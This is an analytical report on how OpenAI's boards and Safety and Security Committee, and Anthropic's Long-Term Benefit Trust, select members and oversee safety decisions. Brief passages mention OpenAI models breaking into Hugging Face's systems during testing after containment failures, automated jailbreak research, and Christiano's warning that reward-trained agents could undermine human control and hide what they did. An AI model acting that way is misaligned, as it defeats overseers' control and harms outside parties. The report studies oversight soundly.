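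The stated criteria mostly concern the posts people have held. When OpenAI announced directors in March 2024 and July 2026, it did not describe any occasion on which one of them had stopped something profitable because it was dangerous. Some of them may well have done so, but readers cannot tell from the announcements whether they had, or whether the people who chose them asked about it.

### Larry Summers

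Summers joined the board as part of the settlement that ended a five-day crisis, so OpenAI had little time to investigate him. Altman called the three-person group an "initial board", which would have been a natural reason to review its members again after the crisis. There is no public sign that anyone did, and Summers stayed for two years.

In mid-November 2025 a US House committee released emails between Summers and Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. The two had remained friendly long after Epstein pleaded guilty to soliciting prostitution, according to Fortune's *Larry Summers to step back from public commitments after appearance in Epstein* (2025). Summers said on 17 November that he was "deeply ashamed" of the relationship, and he resigned from OpenAI's board on 19 November.

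Summers said his resignation was part of his withdrawal from public commitments (Saudi Gazette, *Larry Summers leaves OpenAI board as scrutiny over Epstein emails intensifies*, 2025). The board said it respected his decision and appreciated his contributions (Hutchinson, *Larry Summers resigns from OpenAI board in wake of Epstein email revelations*, 2025). Neither statement reveals whether other directors had asked him to resign, or what they knew when he joined.

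It is hard to blame OpenAI for not having read private emails. It could have asked Summers directly about associations that might embarrass the board, but that would have helped only if he answered fully. A slower search would have left time to ask more questions of more people, though even a thorough background check might have missed the emails.

The emails raise doubts about Summers's judgement of people, and he was one of the two committee members who had decided whether Altman deserved trust. Those doubts matter because OpenAI kept WilmerHale's report private and asked outsiders to rely on the committee's opinion of it. They do not discredit WilmerHale's work, because its lawyers held the interviews. The emails also have no bearing on whether Summers could judge a dangerous AI model.

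Public pressure ended this appointment within about a week, and as far as outsiders know, the Foundation never had to use its power to remove directors. A director who misjudged a model in a confidential meeting would face no such pressure.

### David Vélez and Robin Vince

On 21 July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that two bank chiefs, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards. Vélez founded Nubank, a digital bank with more than 135 million customers, most of them in Latin America. He previously worked at Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley and was a partner at the venture-capital firm Sequoia. Vince has run BNY, an American bank more than 240 years old, since 2022. Before that he spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, including as treasurer and chief risk officer.

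The Foundation praised the two men's record in global institutions, their "disciplined governance" and their philanthropy. Taylor said their experience would be invaluable as OpenAI served more businesses and people. The announcement does not mention their ability to judge the dangers of AI. Vince came closest when he mentioned "responsible deployment".

OpenAI probably appointed the two bank chief executives partly to prepare for a stock-market listing. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, read the appointments as preparation for a listing, possibly in 2027. OpenAI did not give this as its reason, but a listed company has to satisfy investors and regulators about its accounts. The agreement with the California Attorney General also already requires an audit and risk committee made up solely of independent directors, and two people who run large regulated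 banks would be useful on it.

OpenAI disclosed on the same day that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The timing was probably a coincidence, since recruiting two sitting bank chiefs takes more than a few days. The break-in is a good example of what these directors now oversee. A former chief risk officer would know to ask who had the authority to stop the test and whether that person had anything to gain from letting it run. He would have more trouble judging whether the barriers around the models had ever been strong enough.

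According to Not For Private Gain, both banks are also OpenAI customers, prominent enough that OpenAI profiles them on its website. The Foundation left this out of its announcement.

### Who counts as independent

Not For Private Gain counts six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Besides Vélez and Vince, they are:

- Altman, who has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers
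- Taylor, whose company Sierra builds chatbots with OpenAI's models
- D'Angelo, whose company Quora is a major customer
- Ogunlesi, whose fund is a partner in a $30 billion venture to build AI data centres.

All six sit on the company's board of nine. OpenAI has promised that a majority of that board will be independent. If only working for the company rules a director out, eight of the nine qualify, all except Altman. If all the ties on the critics' list count, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman qualify, which is not a majority. OpenAI has not published the test of independence that the company's board uses.

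The ties differ in strength. A two-month delay to an OpenAI model would hardly affect BNY, and a bank has its own reasons to want a safe product. Taylor's and D'Angelo's companies depend more directly on OpenAI's models. In a statement after the crisis, quoted by 9to5Mac (2024), OpenAI said that D'Angelo's company, Quora, was a large customer and that it had found "customer representation" on the board helpful. Wanting a customer on the board is reasonable, but it is somewhat at odds with calling D'Angelo independent.

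### What OpenAI has not disclosed about its searches

OpenAI has revealed more about how it chose its lawyers in 2023 than about how it has chosen any director since. It reported that the committee had interviewed several law firms. When it announced directors in March 2024, July 2026 and September 2026, it did not name a search firm or mention other candidates, interviews or references. It also did not disclose whether Microsoft or other investors had a say in the appointments.

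The agreement with California requires the company to have a nominating and governance committee of independent directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation of the committee's existence or membership. Even if the committee exists, its role would be unclear, because the Foundation's board appoints the company's directors and elects its own new members.

Altman belongs to that board. Unless he recused himself, he could vote on every director who joined after March 2024, and those directors' duties include deciding whether he keeps his job. OpenAI has not disclosed whether he took part. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to him. Outsiders cannot easily check this, but the safety committee's two formal requests to delay a model are some evidence against it.

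Stockholders can vote to remove directors but not to appoint them. A two-thirds vote can remove up to a third of the company's board in any 12 months, or three people on a board of nine, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). When the restructuring closed, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of the company, and employees and other investors held 47 per cent. If votes follow those stakes, these holders could reach two-thirds without the Foundation only if about nine-tenths of their shares voted the same way. Investors could therefore remove a director for holding up a profitable model, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

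### Corporate experience and technical risk

The events of 2023 are the strongest evidence for appointing experienced corporate directors. The old board included one of the world's best-known AI researchers and a specialist in AI policy, but its worst mistakes had nothing to do with AI. Someone with years of experience as a general counsel, like Seligman, would probably have insisted on questioning the witnesses and talking to Microsoft first.

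Such directors also tend to have money and an established reputation, which should make it easier for them to oppose a chief executive. Safety is only part of their work, since OpenAI also has accounts to audit, contracts to approve and a charity with a stake worth close to $200 billion. Taylor testified in May 2026 that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If Taylor, the chair, sees the Foundation that way, it is understandable that he values philanthropic experience in its directors. But his description leaves out the Foundation's responsibility for overseeing the company's safety decisions.

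The case against a board made up mostly of such people is that they will find it hard to tell whether the tests behind a safety report could have detected the danger. They can more easily ask who wrote the report, whether the writer was under pressure, and what would have counted as a failure. A bank's risk officer can compare a model of loan losses with decades of actual losses. Nobody has a comparable record for loss of control over an AI system, so the habits of a good risk officer are useful at OpenAI, but much of the specific knowledge is not.

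Directors who lack technical knowledge can partly make up for it by hiring experts who report to them and not to the chief executive. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has its own staff to oversee the company. Without such staff, these directors have to depend on the management they supervise, which the old board found unworkable.

The Foundation could also appoint a third safety researcher and give that person a vote on the company's board. The agreement with California would not prevent this, and no corporate director would have to leave.

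## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's two safety researchers have no vote on the company's board, so their formal power over its models comes mainly from the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board that can stop a model's release. The SSC began in 2024 as an advisory group of directors and employees, including Altman. All its members are now directors, and Altman is no longer a member.

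### From advice to a veto

The board set up the committee on 28 May 2024, shortly after OpenAI began training its next major model. Taylor chaired it, and Altman, D'Angelo and Seligman were the other directors on it. Five employees also joined: Aleksander Madry, Lilian Weng, John Schulman and Matt Knight, who led teams working on safety or security, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee would make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safeguards.

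Sutskever and Jan Leike, another senior safety researcher, had left OpenAI earlier that month. Leike accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products", and Fortune (2024) predicted that his criticism would draw attention to Altman's place on the new committee. The objection to Altman's membership is that he was helping to advise the board on whether his own company's safeguards were good enough, and that five of the other members worked for him.

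Nakasone joined the committee in June and Kolter in August. In September the committee finished its review and recommended, among other things, that OpenAI make its safety oversight independent. OpenAI announced a committee of four directors, with Kolter as chair, in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Altman, Taylor and the employees were no longer members. Fortune (2024) took Altman's removal as an attempt to deal with concerns about conflicts of interest. OpenAI's update did not mention his departure.

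The new committee could delay a release until the company had addressed the committee's concerns, although OpenAI said the committee would exercise this authority "along with the full board", which included Altman. The board set out the committee's powers in a unanimous written consent dated 15 September 2024. Such a consent needs every director's agreement, so Altman must have agreed to it. Two years later, OpenAI had still not published the document.

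| Date | Directors on the committee | Employees | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Taylor (chair), Altman, D'Angelo, Seligman; Nakasone from June, Kolter from August | Madry, Weng, Schulman, Knight, Pachocki | Recommends to the board |
| September 2024 | Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman | None | Can delay a release, along with the board |
| October 2025 | The same four | None | Can halt a release, under agreements with two states |
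| September 2026 | The same four and Christiano | None | Unchanged |

The last two rows involve a small inference. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reported that the committee had four members and named Kolter and Nakasone. D'Angelo and Seligman are still on the Foundation's board, and there is no sign that either has left the committee, so it almost certainly has five members today.

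### What the 2025 agreements guarantee

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee part of their conditions for not objecting. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) contains the fullest text. It gives the committee authority to require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting the release of a model, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

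OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines levels of dangerous capability and what the company should do when a model reaches them. The committee could stop a model that worried it even if the model met every requirement in the policy. But OpenAI has not updated the policy since April 2025, and Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that the policy still did not mention this power.

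The memorandum also provides for a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must send California's attorney general the contract and any material amendments, but need not publish them. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never explained which actions it counts as relating to safety and security, so outsiders cannot tell when the company must ask for approval.

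This uncertainty matters most before a release. The committee oversees the development and deployment of models, but halting a release is the only drastic step named in either state's terms. Pausing a training run or an internal test might also count as a mitigation measure, but the company might not think it needs the committee's approval to start a test. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during testing, when there was no release to halt.

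The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and cannot sit on the company's. He may observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives everything that the company's directors regularly receive, plus any additional information they get about the safety and security of AI. The weakness of this arrangement is that the memorandum does not entitle him to information that management withholds from the company's board.

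Neither state's terms require the other members to be independent. The memorandum requires the company's audit, compensation and nominating committees to consist solely of independent directors, but has no such rule for the safety committee. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman all sit on the company's board, so most of the committee owes duties to both organisations. D'Angelo also has commercial ties. He runs Quora, an OpenAI customer, and owns shares in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

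The memorandum partly addresses this by requiring the committee's members, like the company's directors, to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. This duty is clear, but a breach would be hard to prove. OpenAI's mission is to spread the benefits of AI, and delaying a release postpones them, so a member who wants a release for commercial reasons can nearly always cite the mission instead.

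OpenAI must notify California before it makes material changes to the Safety and Security Committee's authority, but it does not need the state's consent, and this requirement does not cover changes of members. OpenAI must also give the Delaware Department of Justice advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might include replacing the committee's chair. Neither state set criteria for choosing future members or limited the board's freedom to replace the present ones. If Kolter left, Christiano would be the only current director who could succeed him without anyone first giving up a seat on the company's board.

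The two states also worded one condition differently. Delaware required that, within a year, at least two directors serve only on the Foundation's board. California required that "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", in addition to the chair, do so. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not qualify and one of the other directors should have left the company's board. Nobody seems to be arguing for this reading, and even the critical *Report Card* accepts that his appointment met the requirement.

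### Choosing Zico Kolter

OpenAI said it appointed Kolter for his "expertise in AI safety and alignment". Taylor praised his technical understanding of safety and of robustness, which is how well an AI system keeps working when someone tries to make it fail. Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, where he had worked for 12 years when OpenAI appointed him.

OpenAI (2024) credited Kolter with developing the first methods for building deep learning models with guaranteed robustness. It also cited his team's 2023 work on bypassing language models' safeguards, which used automated optimisation to search for ways round them instead of relying on people to invent tricks. Other researchers can read and repeat this work, so this part of his expertise is unusually easy to check. The work is good evidence that he can find weaknesses that a model's developers missed,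 which few of OpenAI's other directors could do.

It is not evidence of how he would behave when a release is worth billions of dollars and the tests are inconclusive. OpenAI did not describe him ever facing such a decision, and as a professor he may never have had to. He has been frank about the limits of his foresight, telling O'Brien he thought very few people, even in machine learning, had anticipated the present "explosion of capabilities" and of risks.

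OpenAI disclosed that Kolter was chief expert at the engineering company Bosch and chief technical adviser at Gray Swan, a start-up that works on AI safety and security, and that he had previously been chief data scientist at the software company C3.ai. The Gray Swan role is the most likely to raise a conflict of interest, because AI developers are natural customers for the start-up's work. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether it was a customer or whether Kolter owned shares in Gray Swan.

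Kolter was also close enough to OpenAI's founders to attend its launch party in 2015, O'Brien reported. When he joined the board, he said he looked forward to helping guide "the amazing work being done at OpenAI", according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon's Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee*. New directors tend to say such things, so it would be unfair to read much into the remark. His professorship probably matters more, because it gives him a career that OpenAI cannot end.

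He became chair less than six weeks after joining the board. OpenAI did not explain why it chose him over the other three members, though he was the only AI researcher among them. A year later the two attorneys general kept OpenAI's choice, naming him as chair in their terms. They may have looked into his suitability, but neither has published an assessment.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode and a persistent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that Kolter seemed "like a good choice". His praise is more credible than Taylor's because he had little reason to flatter the company, which had sent someone to his home with a subpoena. Calvin was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. There is still no public sign that it has hired any.

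Kolter told O'Brien in November 2025 that the committee could request delays, but he would not say whether it ever had, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later he testified in the Musk trial about the two formal requests. He added that on many other occasions the committee had delayed a model simply by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority. The lack of resistance could mean that the company respects the committee, or only that the delays were short and caused little disruption.

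### Choosing Paul Christiano

Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee on 9 September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit, but he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. The memorandum guarantees observer rights only to the chair, so Christiano's depend on a commitment from OpenAI.

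The OpenAI Foundation gave more specific reasons for this appointment than for most of its others. It praised his technical judgement and government experience, said he takes seriously the possibility that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, and called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". The last two reasons concern his views and his willingness to express them, which OpenAI had barely mentioned when it appointed bankers and lawyers. They are also fairly easy to check, because he has published his opinions for years.

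From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. There he contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. This method became a standard way to turn language models into usable assistants. Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

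He is also a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. He has worked there on evaluating the most advanced AI models, and he kept the post when he joined OpenAI's board. According to a footnote to the Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself at CAISI from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations".

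The recusal applies to his government work and does not restrict what he does on the committee. It should stop him from influencing the government's treatment of OpenAI or of a competitor's model, but it also means CAISI can no longer use one of its best-known experts for evaluations. The footnote covers decisions he would take part in, but not how he should treat information he already has. He may have seen confidential test results from other developers, and he will now see OpenAI's.

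In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published on the day of the announcement, Christiano (2026) warned of a meaningful risk of losing control of AI "in the very near term", which he put at 4 per cent over the next year. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion. He wrote that joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and asked people to judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

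He also thought developers could, by themselves, improve their safeguards, slow development where necessary, share evidence about the risks and work towards common standards. Outsiders can compare OpenAI's later conduct with this list, but they cannot tell from it what he would do in a particular case, such as when a model has passed tests he does not trust. The Foundation did not say whether anyone had asked him about such cases before he joined.

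### Experts who have worked for a laboratory

Much of the knowledge about the most capable models is held only inside the companies that build them. A board that refused to appoint anyone who had worked at one of these companies would exclude many of the people best able to judge whether a safety test is good. But those people may have friends at the company, still own shares in it, or be reluctant to criticise methods they helped invent.

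The committee's first version included five senior employees, which gave it more inside knowledge but less independence than later versions. In September 2024 OpenAI removed all five, leaving a committee of four with one AI researcher. The members could still talk to the safety teams, but the people who knew the models best no longer took part in deliberations as equals. This was probably the right trade, because an employee who votes to delay a model still works for the people who wanted to release it.

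Christiano's past is a milder problem. He left OpenAI five years before he joined its board, and he does not seem protective of the techniques he worked on. The method he is best known for is a form of reinforcement learning, yet in his statement he warned that OpenAI and others use reinforcement learning to train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and that this could lead the agents to undermine human control and hide what they had done.

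A current financial interest in OpenAI would be more worrying than a past job there, and less is publicly known about it. Early employees of a start-up often keep shares after they leave, and the Foundation's announcement did not disclose whether Christiano has any in OpenAI. If he does, selling them or giving up control of them would remove the doubt. The same standard would affect D'Angelo more.

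Kolter's appointment shows that a board can find real expertise at a university. Academics aren't always fully independent, because they also advise companies, and Kolter advises two. But a professor with part-time industry work has less to lose from annoying OpenAI than one of its suppliers or customers. Based on their disclosed ties, the two experts are probably more independent of OpenAI than D'Angelo is, so expertise and independence conflict less on this committee than one might expect.

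### A critic as a check or as cover

The *Report Card* says Christiano's appointment looks more like a "PR move" than "proactive governance". The Foundation announced it after weeks of bad publicity over the Hugging Face attack and shortly before the states' deadline. On this view, OpenAI can point to a safety committee member who is famous for worrying about AI, while he gets one vote of five and a duty to keep what he learns confidential. He now knows more about OpenAI but can criticise it less freely than he could as an outsider.

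The timing suggests that publicity played a part, but OpenAI could have met the deadline with far less risk of public criticism. It could have moved an existing director off the company's board, as it had planned, or appointed a safety researcher with milder opinions. Instead it chose someone who announced on his first day that the industry was not on track. Raj reported the statement in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, a headline that was bad publicity for OpenAI.

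OpenAI's motive also matters less than Christiano's vote, which counts the same whatever the reason for his appointment. If the committee decides by majority and everyone attends, a decision takes three votes. Kolter used to need the support of two of the other three directors to halt a release. If Christiano agrees with him, he now needs only one of those three, though D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman can still outvote the two researchers.

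Christiano can also resign. He is well known for his work on AI risk, so his departure would be embarrassing, and the prospect of it gives him some influence over colleagues who disagree with him. But he can use this threat only once, and confidentiality might prevent him from explaining why he left. He could also reasonably stay after losing a vote, because his replacement might ask fewer questions. Outsiders therefore cannot take his staying as evidence that he is satisfied.

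His own test of externally verifiable results is the right one, and the committee does badly on it. The public learned about its two requests for a delay only because Musk sued and a lawyer questioned Kolter under oath. OpenAI could publish how many times the committee has delayed or refused a release, and withhold the details until they are no longer sensitive. Until it does something like this, outsiders can't tell whether Christiano has changed any decisions.

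### What part-time members can find out

The committee's members all have other work, and their remit is broad. Kolter told O'Brien that it covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", and his examples included biological weapons, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and the effect of chatbots on people's mental health. Under the 2024 arrangement, company leadership briefs the members on safety evaluations, so they rely on the people they oversee for information, much as the old board relied on Altman.

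All boards depend on management to some extent, but when the company needs this committee's approval for a release, members can refuse to decide until they get an answer. The old board lacked this advantage. Kolter's testimony that requests for more data had delayed models suggests that members do this. Refusing works well when they know what to ask, which is a strong reason to have researchers on the committee, but it doesn't help with a problem nobody has mentioned to them or an internal test the company starts without asking. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the containment failures that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

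The committee would benefit from having its own staff. Under the memorandum, the company must provide, free of charge, the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably requires for its mission, including access to models, research and employees. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation therefore has the legal power to obtain staff, but most of its board members also sit on the company's board, and employees lent by the company would still depend on it for their careers. The Foundation could easily afford to hire a few evaluators itself.

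Members can also hear directly from the company's safety researchers, but only if those researchers feel free to speak. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that Balesni had been discussing his work on keeping models' reasoning open to inspection with board members and executives. They feared that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They were defending their own conduct in a dispute over how they had handled confidential material, and this is only their side of it. But even if OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss them, employees who are unsure what they may share will be more careful about what they tell a director.

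Since November 2026 the committee has had another possible source of information. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was bringing in four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Their protocols include talking to employees and publishing results. These assessors can spend far more time on a model than a part-time director can, and OpenAI does not employ them, although it controls their access. Their work would help the committee most if they reported to it directly, before management could summarise their findings. The Foundation's board could probably insist on this, since it makes the final decision on what support it needs from the company.

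## How the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are chosen

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has seats for five trustees, who elect most of the company's directors. Whoever picks the trustees therefore indirectly affects Anthropic's decisions about risk.

### The first five trustees

Anthropic wrote an earlier version of the trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for its first large funding round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so Anthropic used the time to look for flaws in the legal design and consider candidates.

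Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. Besides good character, the board wanted "a deep understanding of the risks, benefits, and trajectory of AI". Paul Christiano clearly had this. Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah ran global health charities, and Anthropic did not explain how it had assessed their understanding of AI. They may well have impressed the board in their interviews, but outsiders cannot check because Anthropic's announcement included neither the interview questions nor the names of other candidates.

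### How sitting trustees choose new ones

Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect new ones. Before doing so, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, according to Morley and colleagues, who do not mention a company veto.

When Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, joined the trust, he said his conversations with "Dario, Daniela, and the LTBT team" had made clear that Anthropic takes the risks seriously, according to Anthropic. Dario Amodei is the company's chief executive and Daniela Amodei its president, and both are directors. So Fontaine, while a candidate, had talked to two of the people the trust is meant to hold to the mission.

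Such meetings are useful because executives may know of a conflict of interest that the trustees have missed, and candidates should find out whom they will be dealing with. But the trustees also depend on the company for information, so they might drop a candidate the Amodeis disliked even though nobody had a veto. Anthropic has not disclosed when the trustees consult the company, or whether an executive has ever objected to a candidate. The problem is milder than at OpenAI, where Altman is a voting member of a board that chooses its own members.

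According to Anthropic, trustees own no shares in the company, receive none of its profits, and are paid only for their time and service. This removes the most obvious reason for a trustee to want a risky model released, but not every financial tie.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 after seven months as a trustee to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He reports to Daniela Amodei, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. A trustee who hopes for a senior job at the company has a reason to please its executives, even if he owns no shares. It is not publicly known when Cuéllar and Anthropic began to discuss the job, and he may not have considered it while he was a trustee. Anthropic could remove this doubt by making trustees wait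 a year or two before working for the company. Its public descriptions of the trust mention no such rule.

Donations could create a similar tie. In October 2026 Anthropic promised 5 per cent of its shares to a fund that will give money to philanthropic organisations. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reports an expected valuation of more than $1.4 trillion, which would make those shares worth about $70 billion. Shah runs a charity and Fontaine runs a think tank, and the ban on shares and profits would not obviously stop either organisation from accepting a grant.

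### Nine trustees in just over three years

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported the latest appointment, which left one of the five seats empty.

| Trustee | Joined | Position when appointed | Reason given | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | Head of RAND, a policy research organisation | General criteria of the first search | December 2023, to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
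| Kanika Bahl | 2023 | Head of Evidence Action | The same | January 2026, end of term |
| Neil Buddy Shah | 2023 | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | The same | Still chair |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | The same | April 2024, for a post at the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI |
| Zach Robinson | 2023 | Interim head of Effective Ventures US | The same | January 2026, end of term |
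| Richard Fontaine | June 2025 | Head of the Center for a New American Security | "extensive national security experience" | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January 2026 | Head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | "exceptional background in law, governance, and international affairs" | August 2026, for a job at Anthropic |
| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 | Economist, former chair of the Federal Reserve | "expertise, independence, and sound judgment" | Still serving |
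| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 | Astrophysicist at Harvard | Followed evidence even against "the prevailing wisdom of the field" | Still serving |

Only Shah remains of the first five trustees, and this turnover has left very few people to elect new ones. The trust had three members when it appointed Bernanke (Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar) and three when it appointed Stubbs. If a simple majority is enough, two people could have decided each appointment. Shah has been a trustee for every election, so he has probably had more influence on the trust's membership than anyone else since 2023.

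In its announcements, Anthropic praises the new trustees mostly for their expertise and the posts they have held, much as OpenAI does with its directors. Stubbs is a partial exception, because Anthropic also pointed to something he had got right. He belonged to one of the teams that discovered in the 1990s that the universe's expansion is accelerating, which few physicists had expected. His record is evidence that he can accept an unwelcome result, but weaker evidence of how he would act if accepting it cost a company billions.

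Bernanke has a longer public record of judging a rare disaster than anyone else on the trust, and it is mixed. In March 2007 he told Congress that the trouble in subprime mortgages seemed "likely to be contained". He then led the Federal Reserve's response to the worst financial crisis since the Great Depression. Shah cited that response as an example of the judgement the trust looks for, but did not mention the forecast. The trustees may still have been right to choose Bernanke, since someone who has missed a catastrophe may be slower to believe the next reassuring report. They may also have asked him what he learned from the mistake.

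### A good-governance body or a safety body

Two of the first five trustees had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and whose members have long worried about AI. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* named them as Christiano and Robinson. Robinson went on to run the Centre for Effective Altruism. Both have left the trust, and their successors come from national security, law, economics and physics.

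Matheny already brought national security experience in 2023, so in that respect the change is smaller than it looks. The bigger difference is that none of the four current trustees has worked mainly on AI safety. Among the newer trustees, Cuéllar probably came closest, having co-led California's working group on the most capable AI models, but he has also left.

Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic still describes it as partly a safety body. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, lists AI safety first among the fields in which the trustees are intended to have expertise. Anthropic filed it on 26 October, a few days after Stubbs joined, and by then the list described the trustees of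 2023 better than the current ones.

Anthropic argues that trustees should have varied backgrounds because AI will affect far more than technology and business. When it announced Cuéllar's appointment, Anthropic (2026) mentioned global health, international security and society as a whole. A trust of five AI researchers might overlook how a government would react to a dangerous model, or how mass unemployment would affect public support for the company. Trustees also elect directors rather than run tests themselves, and someone who has spent a career hiring people and running institutions may choose directors better than a researcher would.

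Another point in the trust's favour is that its members did not simply choose people like themselves, which is the usual fear about bodies that pick their own members. The charity executives picked a defence expert, and later trustees picked a central banker and a physicist. However, all four newcomers have long experience of leading or advising established institutions. They may be good at questioning executives but reluctant to take a step that most respected people would consider extreme.

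Mowshowitz's argument is stronger, mainly because of what Anthropic said the trust was for. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that the trust was needed because of "the potential for extreme events", and expected the trustees to leave ordinary commercial strategy alone. One example it gave of the trust's role was making sure that the company's leaders had an incentive to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks. To elect directors who can do this, trustees must be able to recognise when a candidate is defending a weak test. They can ask outside experts, but they first have to know which experts to trust. One specialist among five trustees would help a good deal and leave plenty of room for people with other backgrounds, and the trust had an empty seat in October 2026.

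### Removing a trustee who judges badly

Morley and colleagues present the one-year terms as a way to make trustees re-evaluate one another often, but do not describe any way to remove a trustee mid-term. A year is usually not long to wait, but it could be too long if the trustee's mistake concerns a model that is about to be released.

It is hard to tell whether the trustees have ever refused to renew a colleague's term. When Bahl and Robinson left in January 2026, Anthropic announced that they had "concluded their terms". Both had served since 2023, so their colleagues must have renewed their terms at least once. They may have decided to leave, or the other trustees may have decided not to re-elect them. Both praised Anthropic warmly when they left, which suggests a friendly parting, but such statements are usually friendly, and the announcement might have read much the same if the trustees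 had dropped someone for poor judgement.

Short terms also make it easier for the trustees to drop a colleague who often disagrees with them. That colleague needs to be reappointed within a year, and the others can let the term run out without giving a reason. Longer terms would better protect a body that is supposed to resist pressure at critical moments.

The trustees can also be held to account in court. The trust exists for a purpose rather than for named beneficiaries, and Delaware law lets its founding agreement name who can enforce it, in this case the company and certain long-standing stockholders. Both have much more reason to sue trustees who hold the company back too much than trustees who neglect safety, so a member of the public who feared a dangerous model could not rely on either to act.

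The trustees have a right to information from Anthropic that is reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse a request to protect customers' confidential information, or when the burden of a request would clearly far outweigh its benefit. Morley and colleagues do not say who decides what is reasonable, which matters even if these exceptions sound sensible.

### The argument that stockholders could override the trust

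In 2024 *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI developers' safety practices, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. Anthropic had disclosed that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but not how large that majority had to be. The concern was natural at the time because Anthropic had raised $7 billion within a year, mostly from Amazon and Google.

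The blog then obtained Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware and published the numbers in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. From November 2025, a change to the trust's powers in the charter needed one of two kinds of approval:

- 85 per cent of all voting power, leaving out the trust's own stock
- 75 per cent of the founders' voting common stock, half of the stock from the first large funding round, and 75 per cent of the other voting preferred stock.

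Until then, lower thresholds had applied: 75 per cent of all voting power, or simple majorities of the same three groups.

At least 75 per cent of the board also had to agree, which meant four of the five directors. Once the trust had elected three directors, weakening it would have required votes from at least two of those three. AI Lab Watch recognised this as a strong protection.

AI Lab Watch kept its main objection, however. The charter is only one of the documents governing the trust, and the Trust Agreement was unpublished, so it might have contained an easier way to overrule the trustees. AI Lab Watch also found that the trust would get only five days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes, which would give part-time trustees very little time to find lawyers and agree on a response. The blog admitted that it lacked the legal background to find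 a well-hidden loophole, so its failure to find one is only weak reassurance.

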